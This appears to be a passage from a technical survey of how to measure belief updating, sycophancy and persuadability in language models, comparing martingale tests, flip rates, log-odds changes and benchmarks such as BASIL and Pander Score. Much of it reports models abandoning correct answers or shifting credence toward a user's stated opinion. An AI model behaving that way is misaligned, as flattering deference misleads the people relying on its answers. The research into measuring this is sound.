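A researcher who averaged log-odds changes might conclude that this agent is biased against the claim, although it follows Bayes' rule exactly. The normalised difference z would be misleading in the same way, because its expected value is −0.36. The probability difference d is suitable for this test, unlike the log-likelihood ratio, because it averages 0 for an agent that follows Bayes' rule. The ratio r also works, because r − 1 is d divided by the prior, but it is a poor choice because it is unstable when the prior is near 0.

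The prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors, so it must lie between them. This can be checked without calculating the average. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.50 before a test, 0.80 after one result, and 0.60 after the only other possible result, its answers are incoherent however likely each result is.

In an experiment, an agent's average change in credence should be near zero only if the evidence arrives about as often as the agent expects. If every conversation includes the remark that a bridge opened before 1900, even a perfect Bayesian's credence will rise on average. A mistaken prior has a similar effect. Suppose claims with a credence of 0.20 are true half the time. Half the test results will be positive, and the average posterior will be 0.28, though every update is correct. A non-zero average change therefore shows that something is wrong with either the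 updates or the expectations behind them, but not which.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a test from the same property. They define the uncertainty of a credence p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.50 and zero at 0 and 1. The movement from p to a posterior q is (q − p)². For a Bayesian, the average of q is p, so the expected movement is

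E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p × E[q] + p² = E[q²] − p²,

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − E[q] + E[q²] = E[q²] − p².

For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the likelihoods. In the example with a prior of 0.20, the expected movement is 0.32 × 0.30² + 0.68 × 0.141², or 0.042. Uncertainty starts at 0.16, then rises to 0.25 after a positive result or falls to 0.055 after a negative one. Its expected value after the result is 0.118, so the expected fall is also 0.042.

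Suppose a model gives each result twice its proper weight in log-odds. Its probability rises to 0.80 after a positive result and falls to 0.015 after a negative one. Its expected movement is 0.138, which is more than the expected fall in its uncertainty, 0.098.

Both quantities can be summed over a series of updates. If the truth eventually becomes known, the expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty. For example, the probability that two fair coins both land heads starts at 1/4, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0, for a total movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1 after the second flip, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected total movement is 3/16.

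A single series can be enough to reject Bayesian updating. Augenblick and Rabin show that an agent who starts at 0.50 and eventually learns the truth has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69. A model that swings between 0.25 and 0.75 eleven times exceeds this. But very little movement in a single series can't justify a rejection, because a Bayesian may have received little news. For tests on many updates, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 70 updates as large as those in the example.

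They applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified. By contrast, prices in a large sports betting market passed the test once very rapid changes were removed from the data.

Too much movement commonly comes from a weight above 1 on the evidence or below 1 on the prior. Too little movement can come from underrating the evidence or overrating the prior. The test therefore detects a fault but doesn't show which weight caused it.

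### The martingale score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the martingale property into a measure for language models. They regress the change in probability on the prior, across many questions:

d = M × prior + constant.

The slope M is the martingale score. For a Bayesian with accurate expectations, the average d is 0 at every prior, so M is 0. A positive M means that high credences tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If M is 0.10, d is on average 0.08 higher for a claim with a prior of 0.90 than for one with a prior of 0.10. A negative M means that high credences tend to fall relative to low ones.

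They tested six models, all now old, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference had accepted a scientific paper. The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and system prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect could accumulate across steps. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

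In these experiments the models reasoned without receiving new evidence. Their credences could still reasonably change, since thinking can bring up a forgotten fact or expose a mistake, but the direction of the change should not be predictable from the starting credence.

A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, supplied the credences by reading each step and giving its own probability for the claim. Its ratings correlated fairly well with those of two human readers (0.88 and 0.72), who rated about 20 questions each. However, the judge's probability after each step may reflect how much of the argument it has read. If a model has already settled on an answer and sets out its reasons one by one, the judge's probability will rise with each reason while the model's own credence does not change. The score would then indicate entrenchment even though the model was only explaining its answer.

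One check used a system prompt that told the models to argue only for their existing belief. This should have raised the score, and it clearly did for forecasts, but the average over all subjects was only 0.082, compared with 0.075 without a system prompt. All three negative scores in the step-by-step experiments came from this prompt, on the paper questions. Perhaps the judge's probability was already so close to 0 or 1 after the opening statement that it had little room to become more extreme.

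He and colleagues found that configurations with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. The fitted Brier score was slightly better than 0.25 at a score of 0 and worse than 0.25 at a score of 0.04. This suggests that the score is relevant to accuracy, though they could not establish the same relation for the paper questions. The association across configurations also doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors.

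### Overreaction to experimental data

New evidence seems to produce the opposite pattern. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments to find the best protein, molecule or set of reaction conditions. In each round, a model proposed a batch of candidates and received the results. A judge model read the proposing model's reasoning and estimated the probability it assigned to each option, such as a particular solvent, being part of the best candidate.

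Martingale scores were negative and movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty at every step. This held whether the prompt named the chemicals, gave only their properties, or replaced them with unrelated words such as kinds of cars and trees. Credences inferred from the models' choices, without the judge, showed the same pattern. The first results moved credences about three times as much as later ones.

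Akke and colleagues conclude that models overreact to new data rather than becoming entrenched in their views. This need not contradict He and colleagues, because a model can become more confident in a view when it has only its own reasoning and still abandon that view too readily when it sees data. But a negative score could also come from giving the prior too little weight. Akke and colleagues suggest that the first batch of data overwrites most of the prior belief, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits giving the data too much weight.

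Overconfident priors are another possible cause. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to claims of which only 70% are true, then sees the result of an 80% accurate test for each and updates by Bayes' rule. Its credence will fall to 0.866 on average, because negative results are more common than it expects. Claims at 0.10 will rise by the same amount if 30% of them are true. The martingale score is then negative and the movement excessive, even though the model responded correctly to the test. Akke and colleagues found signs of overconfidence in the estimated probabilities, but could not tell whether it came from the models or the judge.

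### How noise imitates overreaction

Errors in reading credences push both tests toward a finding of overreaction. Because readings that are too high by chance tend to drop the next time, the model will appear to retreat from high credences. With independent errors of variance σ², a Bayesian's expected martingale score is

−σ² / (variance of true priors + σ²).

If true priors have a standard deviation of 0.20 and readings have an error of 0.10, the score is −0.01/0.05, or −0.20. That is larger in magnitude than the average scores He and colleagues reported. Independent noise could not have produced their positive scores, and it would have hidden some of the entrenchment.

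Noise also adds 2σ² to the measured movement in each update, because both readings contain an error. Here that is 0.02, about half of the true movement in the example with a prior of 0.20. The errors lower the measured uncertainty by the same amount before and after the update, so they don't change the measured fall in uncertainty.

Akke and colleagues corrected for both effects. For the martingale score, they used the credence from one round earlier instead of the current reading, because error in the current reading also affects the update. When there is only one update to study, a second reading of the prior can serve the same purpose.

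Their correction for movement relies on consecutive changes sharing a reading. If that shared reading is too high by 0.10, the change into it is 0.10 too large and the change out of it is 0.10 too small. A Bayesian's true changes are uncorrelated, so the average product of consecutive measured changes is −σ², the negative of the noise variance, which gives an estimate of the noise to subtract. In a simulation of 300 searches by a perfect Bayesian with noisy readings, correcting for noise changed the martingale score from −0.035 to 0.002 and the excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001.

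The movement correction could also remove some real overreaction. If a model overreacts in one round and reverses itself in the next, its changes are negatively correlated, as they would be with noise, so the formula removes them as noise. Repeated readings of the same credence would give a separate estimate of the noise.

### Errors that martingale tests miss

Like the slope in the coherence test, the martingale score does not detect a constant shift. If a model raises every credence by 0.05, the score is 0, so researchers should report the average d as well.

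The movement test can also miss violations. The excess movement in one update is (2p − 1)(p − q), where p is the credence before and q the credence after, so the test checks for a tendency to drift back toward 0.50. If every credence goes from 0.50 to 0.75, the formula gives exactly 0, as Augenblick and Rabin point out, although the average d of 0.25 reveals the violation.

Opposite errors can also cancel out. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths, starting from a prior of 0.50. People updated too much when the evidence justified a posterior below about 0.60, and too little when it justified a posterior above two thirds. They treated the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was. Sports betting and stock option prices similarly moved too much long before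 the outcome and too little shortly before it.

If language models behave the same way, a single average could make them look nearly Bayesian. To avoid this problem, Augenblick and colleagues grouped updates by the time left before the outcome, then regressed average movement on the average fall in uncertainty. For a Bayesian, the constant would be 0 and the slope 1. In their market data, the constant was positive and the slope was below 1, which showed both errors. The slope β in EDB-Bio has the same weakness as a single average, because the largest updates dominate it.

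A model that ignores all evidence passes every martingale test. Its credences never change, so d, the martingale score, the movement and the fall in uncertainty are all 0. A model can also pass while reacting to text that has no bearing on the claim. Suppose it starts at 0.50 and moves to 0.60 or 0.40, equally often, depending on an irrelevant detail. The average d is 0, and the movement of 0.01 equals the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.24.

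A researcher who knows the outcomes can detect this second model by adding the truth, 0 or 1, as a final credence. If half the claims at each credence are true, the last step from 0.60 or 0.40 adds an average movement, or squared change, of 0.26. This brings the total to 0.27, which exceeds the initial uncertainty of 0.25. The model that ignores evidence still passes if half of its claims at 0.50 are true, because its only change is the final step of 0.50, which gives a movement of 0.25. Detecting that failure requires evidence that the researcher knows to be informative.

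## Measuring sycophancy

Researchers usually measure sycophancy with a flip rate. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), for instance, reports the share of trials in which a model abandons its first answer under pressure from a user. A flip rate works with any model, needs no probabilities, and records something users would notice, but it is a poor guide to how much the user changed the model's confidence in its answer.

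If a model's credence in the right answer to a yes-or-no question falls from 0.55 to 0.45, its answer flips, although the log-odds shift by only 0.40. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 shifts the log-odds by 2.74, almost seven times as much, but doesn't change the answer.

### Why firm answers flip less

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured a model's initial preference for its answer separately from the user's influence on it. They gave 13 open models a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a remark such as "I think the answer is B" in front of it, where B was wrong. The initial preference, or lead, is the log-odds of the model's own answer against B without the remark. The user's influence, or push, is how much the remark reduces that lead. The model can switch to B only if the push is at least as large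 as the lead.

The 13 models were versions of five systems at successive stages of training, from base models to finished assistants. Training made the top answer's lead over the next-best answer roughly 2 to 20 times as large, depending on the system and the questions. The finished assistants flipped less often than the base models, but the user's remark shifted them at least as much. They flipped less mainly because they were surer of their answers to begin with, including the wrong ones, so it would be a mistake to read their lower flip rate as resistance to the user.

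However, the size of a push depends on the scale of a model's logits. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1, an assistant has a lead of 3, and a remark pushes both by 1.5, so that only the base model flips. If the assistant's logits are three times too large for its accuracy, correcting them gives a lead of 1 and a push of 0.5, so the remark did move the assistant less than the base model. Overly large logits are a realistic worry, because the finished assistants typically gave their chosen answer a probability of 0.89 or more, well above their accuracy. Dividing all the logits by three doesn't change which answer has the highest logit, so the correction wouldn't affect the flip rate.

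Uncertainty about the lead also affects claims about where sycophancy comes from. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used published benchmarks to track three open systems through training. One benchmark was SycEval (Fanous and colleagues, 2025), in which a user disputes the model's answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals. The rate at which SmolLM3 abandoned right answers on SycEval fell from 65.9% for the base model to 42.6% for the final one. On questions of opinion, the rate at which it sided with the user rose from 71.4% to 91.7%. The fall could mean that the final model gave users' rebuttals less weight, or only that it was more confident in its answers to begin with. The opinion score has a different limitation, because it doesn't record what the model would have answered if the user had not stated an opinion.

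Yang and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences is probably not the main source of sycophancy, because the rates were about as high before that stage. That seems a fair reading, but the rates could hide opposite changes in the lead and the push.

A benchmark with more borderline questions would make the same model look much more sycophantic. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models on 240 short moral dilemmas and compared each reply with a control that omitted the user's remark. When the user stated the opposite opinion, the rate of flipped answers rose by about 40 percentage points more on dilemmas where a model's repeated answers had been divided than on those where they had all agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the increase was 91.7 points on the ten dilemmas where it was most divided and 25.5 points over the whole set.

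Huang and Zhang also found almost no correlation (−0.01 on average) between how models ranked when the user stated an opinion and how they ranked when the user disputed an answer. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38.1 points, while a mild objection raised it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the objection had the larger effect, at 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the opinion. A plain flip rate counts every change of answer as sycophancy, including corrections. When the user objected on arithmetic problems, one model tended to rework the problem and correct itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any new work.

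Some studies report probabilities as well as how often models flip their answers. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tests ways to reduce sycophancy by altering models' internal activations. It reports changes in both the sycophancy rate and the log-odds of the answer that agrees with the user. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) reports how much probability 22 models moved from the right answer to a wrong one that the user asserted. The measures conflict for two of the older models it tested.

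| Model | Gave the asserted answer | Change in probability of the right answer | Change in probability of the asserted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 94% | −0.33 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 80% | −0.51 | +0.69 |

Qwen looks worse by the share of answers that followed the user, but GPT-4 looks worse by both changes in probability. Qwen's probability of answering correctly had less room to fall, because it answered only 44% of the questions correctly without the user's claim, compared with 72% for GPT-4. The two changes in each row also differ in size because the questions have four options, so the asserted answer can gain probability from the other wrong answers as well as from the correct one. On a yes-or-no question, the two changes would be the same size.

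### An opinion can be good evidence

None of these measures shows how much of the movement was excessive. The users in *PARROT* claim relevant expertise, such as years of clinical practice. Suppose physicians name a particular option 60% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 6, so when a physician names that option, a Bayesian's log-odds for it should rise by 1.79. A model that moves by 2.5 has moved 0.71 too far. If the speaker were guessing at random, all 2.5 would be excessive.

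One way around this is to choose questions on which the user's opinion should count for almost nothing. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, used 349 claims about the world, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. On such claims a user is unlikely to know anything that the model does not. They generated 32 prompts for each claim, ranging from sceptical to convinced, and discarded any that contained new facts or arguments. Other models then judged how much credence the prompt and the reply each expressed. For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

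log-odds in the reply = constant + slope × log-odds in the prompt.

The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100. With a score of 20, raising the user's apparent credence from 0.50 to 0.90 would move the model's reply from 0.50 to about 0.61. The constant accounts for the model's own credence in each claim, so the method doesn't need to measure the prior separately.

Claude Fable 5 scored 1 and GLM-5.2 scored 28 when the user discussed the claim. The scores rose to 19 and 70 when the user gave the model a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a notice that repeats an exaggerated health statistic. These tasks covered only cases where the truth seemed to matter to the user or someone else.

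The size of a Pander Score depends on the prompts. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, a large difference given that the leading models' scores range from 1 to 28. The ranking of the models was much more stable. Botas and colleagues also point out that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could get a good score. A score of zero is the right target only if the user's opinion carries no information, which is plausible for a question about social media and teenage anxiety, but not for one about the age of a bridge at the end of the user's street.

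Some of the movement may come from the mention of an option rather than from anyone's opinion. Yao and colleagues found that the sentence "One of the listed options is B" pushed the models toward B. The effect was between half and all of that produced by a statement that a professor had chosen B. Without such a control, researchers would mistake the effect of repeating a letter for deference to the speaker.

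Comparing questions gives another clue. The same remark should shift a Bayesian's log-odds by the same amount whether the first answer was firm or hesitant. Yao and colleagues tested this by having the user say "I think the answer is B" after the assistant had answered. The assistants switched to B on 61 to 100% of the questions they had got right, and several switched almost as often on their firmest answers as on their weakest. For those assistants, the remark must have shifted the log-odds more when the first answer was firm. Yao and colleagues call this compliance rather than a response to evidence.

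This behavior looks like a fault, but it may have nothing to do with the user. A model that gives its prior almost no weight would behave the same way whoever proposed the new answer, and Kawada and Kellis found that models discount their priors even more when the proposal comes from a tool than when it comes from a user. Showing that the user matters requires comparing proposals from the user with proposals from another source.

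### The user and a third party

BASIL, a framework by Atwell and colleagues, makes that comparison. Its questions come from three tasks: forecasting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether a behaviour is socially acceptable. In one example, Anna skips a friend's wedding because it is too far away. The evidence in her favour is that she supports three children and cannot take more time off work.

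The model gives the probability that the action is moral under three conditions. The neutral prompt contains the evidence but no opinion. In the third-party prompt, a person with a common first name believes that the action is moral because of the evidence. The user prompt replaces the name with "I". Suppose the three probabilities are 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80. The log-odds rise by 0.23 from the neutral to the third-party condition, which is the effect of including someone's opinion. They rise by another 0.54 from the third-party to the user condition, for a total of 0.77, and BASIL treats the second rise as sycophancy.

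The table gives the average changes when each model answered once. The models are small or old by current standards.

| Model | Neutral to third party | Third party to user | Neutral to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

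The first two columns should add up to the third. For Phi-4 they clearly don't, perhaps because log-odds are undefined at 0 and 1 and different items dropped out of each average.

The user's opinion moved every model further than a third party's did. Subtracting the third-party movement also changes how the models rank. GPT-4o mini moved further than Phi-4 between the neutral and user conditions, but about four fifths of its movement would have happened whoever held the opinion. The part specific to the user was more than twice as large for Phi-4 as for GPT-4o mini.

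Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that a user who mentions only one person's opinion may seem to share it, so the third-party effect could already include some sycophancy. Another problem is that the neutral prompt has the model suppose that the evidence is true, whereas the other two present the evidence as somebody's reason for a belief. A careful reader might trust it less in that form, which could explain why a third party's support slightly lowered the credences of both Llama models. The comparison between third party and user is the cleanest of the three because only the speaker changes.

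### Error against the model's own posterior

BASIL also measures whether sycophancy makes a model less coherent. It calculates the root-mean-square difference, in units of probability, between the model's stated posterior and the one that follows from its own prior and likelihoods. It then compares this error in the user condition with the error in the neutral condition.

Suppose the calculated posterior is 0.57. If a model gives 0.65 in the neutral condition and 0.80 to the user, its error rises from 0.08 to 0.23. A second model that gives 0.45 and then 0.55 also moves toward the user's view, by 0.40 in log-odds, but its error falls from 0.12 to 0.02.

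Atwell and colleagues took the items on which a model moved toward the user and split them by whether its neutral answer had been too high or too low. The user's opinion raised the error by 0.03 to 0.21, depending on the model, when the neutral answer had been too high, and lowered it by 0.09 to 0.36 when the answer had been too low. They call this reduction a "compensatory distortion", in which social pressure happens to correct a model that gave the evidence too little weight. Over all items, the two effects largely cancelled. GPT-4o mini's error, for example, fell by 0.01 even though its log-odds had moved 0.40 toward the user.

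Error must rise when an answer already above the calculated posterior goes up, so only the size of the rise is informative. The fall in error for answers that were too low is not quite guaranteed, because a large enough increase could overshoot the posterior by more than the original shortfall.

The calculated posterior, which is the standard in all three conditions, uses the evidence about Anna's children and her work but not the user's opinion. Measuring error this way gives the opinion no weight, although BASIL assumes that an opinion can be evidence. A model that gave the opinion exactly the right weight would still have a larger error if its neutral answer had matched the posterior. To fix this, a researcher could also ask the model how likely the user would be to hold the opinion if the claim were true and if it were false, and include that likelihood ratio in the calculation.

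Atwell and colleagues also excluded the 6.3% of cases in which the calculated posterior was undefined because the model's own answers implied that the evidence had a probability of 0. In another 16.7%, the posterior was exactly 0 or 1. When it is 1, any lower answer from the model counts as updating too little, and any shift toward agreeing with a user who supports the claim reduces the error. These extreme posteriors could therefore account for part of the apparent benefit of sycophancy.

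The share of extreme posteriors fell to 4.9% after Atwell and colleagues calibrated the priors, adjusting them to match how often the claims were true. Calibration did not change the likelihoods, so most of the extreme posteriors must have come from priors at or very near 0 or 1. However, priors can be calibrated only where the truth is known, so the method can't be used for moral questions, and sycophancy on those was one of the main things BASIL was meant to measure.

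### How the measure reorders the models

Atwell and colleagues chose log-odds for their main results because very small starting probabilities can produce huge outliers in a ratio. Their appendix also gives the average relative change, which is r − 1, the rise in probability divided by the starting probability. Both columns here use the same answers to compare the neutral condition with the user condition.

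| Model | Average relative change | Average log-odds change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.019 | 1.161 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.469 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.406 | 0.398 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.239 | 0.152 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.209 | 0.641 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.099 | 0.294 |

Both columns describe the same behaviour, but the models' ranking depends on the measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 is slightly more sycophantic than Mistral 7B by relative change, but Mistral is more than four times as sycophantic as Haiku by log-odds change and ranks second of the six models instead of fifth.

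This is probably because the models started from different probabilities. The ratio r can't rise much when the starting probability is high, so a model whose neutral answers are mostly high will look less sycophantic when measured by relative change.

Calibration supports this explanation. After correcting each prior, Atwell and colleagues adjusted the posteriors to match by multiplying the posterior odds by a constant. For a given item, the constant is the same whether or not the user gives an opinion, so it cancels in the log-odds change but not in the relative change. Mistral's log-odds change went from 0.641 to 0.651, and Haiku's stayed at 0.152. Their relative changes rose to 0.630 and 0.476. An adjustment unrelated to the user's influence therefore reversed the models' order by relative change, putting Mistral ahead on both measures.

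Whether a treatment appears to have worked also depends on the measure. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on whichever of its own answers came closest to Bayes' rule, and trained it to give the same answers in all three conditions. The results with calibrated probabilities were as follows.

| How the model gave its probability | Version | Average relative change | Average log-odds change |
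|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Original | 2.9 | 1.15 |
| One answer | Fine-tuned | 12.1 | 0.79 |
| Five sampled answers | Original | 11.7 | 0.48 |
| Five sampled answers | Fine-tuned | 2.4 | 0.77 |

When the model gave one answer per question, fine-tuning cut sycophancy by about a third measured in log-odds but quadrupled it in relative terms. With five sampled answers per question, sycophancy rose in log-odds and fell in relative terms. In either case, a researcher could report that fine-tuning had worked or that it had failed, depending on which measure they chose.

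A few very low starting credences are enough to produce such figures. Suppose that the user's opinion raises a model's credence from 0.30 to 0.45 on 98 of 100 questions, and from 0.001 to 0.60 on the other two. The average relative change is 12.5 and the average log-odds change is 0.78, close to the published values for the fine-tuned model with one answer. The two questions contribute 96% of the relative change but only 19% of the log-odds change. If the model had started at 0.01 on those two questions, less than one percentage point higher, the average relative change would have been 1.7.

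Log-odds are the better choice here, although the result can depend on clipping when probabilities are tiny. But the comparison between conditions matters at least as much as the formula. All the figures in the last table compare the user condition with the neutral one. For the step from third party to user alone, fine-tuning reduced the log-odds change from 1.17 to 0.11 with one answer and from 0.33 to 0.21 with five. The effect of a third party's opinion rose from −0.05 to 0.67 with one answer and from 0.17 to 0.57 with five. The fine-tuned model responded more to opinions in general but gave less extra weight to the user's, so under both methods fine-tuning reduced sycophancy as BASIL defines it.

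### The user and more reliable sources

A model can also avoid sycophancy by ignoring everyone's suggestions. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues described earlier, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from reliable sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 turned down many correct suggestions.

Which model distinguishes better between a user and a reliable source again depends on the measure. Sonnet 5 does better by the difference in adoption rates, which is 20 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and 6 for Opus 5. The ratios of the rates are almost equal, at 1.26 for Sonnet 5 and 1.29 for Opus 5. For Sonnet 5, the odds of adopting a reliable source's suggestion are about 14 times the odds of adopting a user's, compared with 1.4 times for Opus 5. The figure of 14 is fragile because Sonnet 5's rate for the reliable source, 98%, is so close to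 the maximum. A rate of 97% would have reduced the figure to 9. Still, neither the difference nor the odds support the impression given by the users' suggestions alone that Opus 5 is simply the better judge.

Shapira and colleagues note that such rates may partly reflect how strongly each model holds its first answer. If Opus 5 gives its own answers a higher probability than other models do, it will change them less often, whoever suggests an alternative. To allow for this, they also compared each model with itself, with and without system prompts that warned against deferring to the user. In two open models, they also altered the internal activations. Treatments that made a model adopt fewer of the user's suggestions also made it adopt fewer from reliable sources. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

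They think comparing a model with itself holds its confidence in its first answers constant. This may not hold, because a warning against deference could also make the model more confident in those answers. For models that provide token probabilities, this could be checked by measuring the first answer's lead in probability over the alternatives with and without the warning.

The same study tested whether models defer to the user more than to other sources. Models adopted an unsupported wrong answer more often when it came from the user than when it came from an acquaintance the user quoted, which agrees with BASIL. But they adopted it even more often when it came from an expert or a textbook. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models switched to the source's answer more often than the user's. Models also behaved about the same whether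 the user or only a private grader would see the reply. They don't seem to agree only to please a user who will see the reply, though training for approval could have left a habit that persists even when the user won't see it.

One of the experiments comes close to supplying the likelihood ratio that most studies lack. The prompt stated that a source had been right on 20%, 50% or 90% of previous questions. If a question has ten options and the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, then, as in the earlier calculator example, the log-odds of the suggested option against any other should shift by log [accuracy/(1 − accuracy)] + log 9. This is 4.39 for a source that is right 90% of the time, 2.20 for 50%, and 0.81 for 20%.

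Shapira and colleagues found that models adopted more suggestions as the stated accuracy rose, as they should. Comparing the log-odds changes with these values would show whether the models also updated by the right amount. The values would need adjusting for this study, because the researchers deliberately suggested the most tempting wrong answer, and a suggestion that matches a common mistake is weaker evidence than the even spread implies.

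They also found a practical reason to measure both kinds of response. In two small open models, they zeroed 1,000 weights that contributed to deference toward users. The models became less sycophantic by flip rate and by log-odds change, while their general abilities stayed largely intact. But the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, which a study that tested only users' suggestions would have missed.

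### Prompts that change two things at once

All these comparisons assume that the prompts differ only in the feature under study. SycEval tested whether a user's objection has more effect before or after the model answers. On mathematics problems, it found more sycophancy when the objection came before the answer (61.75%) than when it came after (56.52%). *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the wording differed as well as the timing. At the two mildest of the four levels of objection, the user named a particular answer when objecting beforehand, but only said that the model was wrong when objecting afterwards.

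Gupta and colleagues added the missing version, in which the user speaks after the model and names an answer. This let them change one feature at a time. They measured the follow rate, the share of replies that gave the answer the user favoured. The table shows the effect of each change on this rate, in percentage points. A positive timing effect means that objecting first had more influence.

| Model and type of question | Naming an answer | Objecting before the model answers |
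|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

When both users named an answer, objecting first had less influence in three of the five tests, whereas SycEval found that it had more. The free-form results combine all four levels of objection. For Llama-3.1-8B, naming an answer added 49.5 points at the mildest level but only a few points at the two strongest, where SycEval's original wording already named an answer. These figures cannot be used to correct SycEval's published rates because the audit used small open models and SycEval tested commercial ones.

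Part of the naming effect may be built into the follow rate, because a model told only that it is wrong has to guess which answer the user prefers. But changing the measure would not have fixed the original comparison, which needed another prompt. The prompt "I think the answer is B" contains more information about B than "I think you are wrong" does. A flip rate, a log-odds change, a difference and a ratio would all include the effect of that information.

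An instruction meant to make replies easy to grade can change the measured rate of sycophancy. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction to answer with a single letter from the user's objection to the original question. They compared two models on 36 questions that both had answered correctly. The change raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave in by 19.0 percentage points and lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by 7.8 points. The gap between the models therefore shifted by almost 27 points, although the questions and the user's arguments stayed the same. The instruction's wording also changed slightly, so its position may not explain the whole effect.

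## Measuring persuadability

Studies of persuasion measure how much arguments or advice change a model's views, or how much a model changes people's views. A user who says only that a bridge opened before 1900 is offering an opinion, but one who adds that the date is carved into one of the piers is giving an argument, which may justify a large update.

Researchers can obtain a probability from a model, but people typically rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used this scale for statements such as "Social media are making people stupid". A rating of 70 doesn't mean that the person gives the statement a probability of 0.70, so the log-odds of a rating have no clear meaning. Subtracting one rating from another still makes sense.

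### What each measure reports

Much of the research on people reports changes in attitude in percentage points. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys this research and describes a large study in which a single model-written message shifted attitudes to policies by about 6 points compared with a control group. Moore and colleagues reverse the sign of the change when the model argues against a statement, so a positive change is always in the persuader's direction.

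Other studies count changes of stance. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often a model ends up giving the false answer that another model argued for. It also checks whether the persuaded model still answers questions about neighbouring facts correctly, which helps distinguish a specific change of stance from general confusion.

A third group of measures compares whole distributions of answers. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, had models with invented personas try to convince one another of statements from wartime propaganda, and scored each attempt by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the listener's beliefs before and after. Roy asked about each belief in five wordings because an earlier benchmark had found that models' answers often varied with the wording. That benchmark also added a plus or minus sign to the divergence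 to show the direction of the change. Nguyen and colleagues measure how far a prompt moves a model's answers toward a target distribution, using the Wasserstein distance (the smallest possible total of probability moved times the distance it moves to turn one distribution into the other). If the target puts all the probability on "Yes" for a yes-or-no question, this distance is the probability the model gives to "No".

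The table applies these measures to two rises in the probability of "Yes", using natural logarithms.

| Measure | From 0.40 to 0.70 | From 0.60 to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 30 |
| Change of stance | yes | no |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.046 | 0.063 |
| Change in log-probability of "Yes" | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Log-odds change | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Fall in distance from a certain "Yes" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
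| Judge's rating, 0 to 100 | depends on the judge | depends on the judge |

Only the first rise changes the answer. The first rise is also larger when measured by the log-probability of "Yes", while the second is larger when measured by the divergence or the log-odds. A judge's rating can't be calculated from the probabilities. A judge that estimated the credence before and after might report a change of 30, but the rating from a judge that scores the amount of change directly depends on how it uses the scale.

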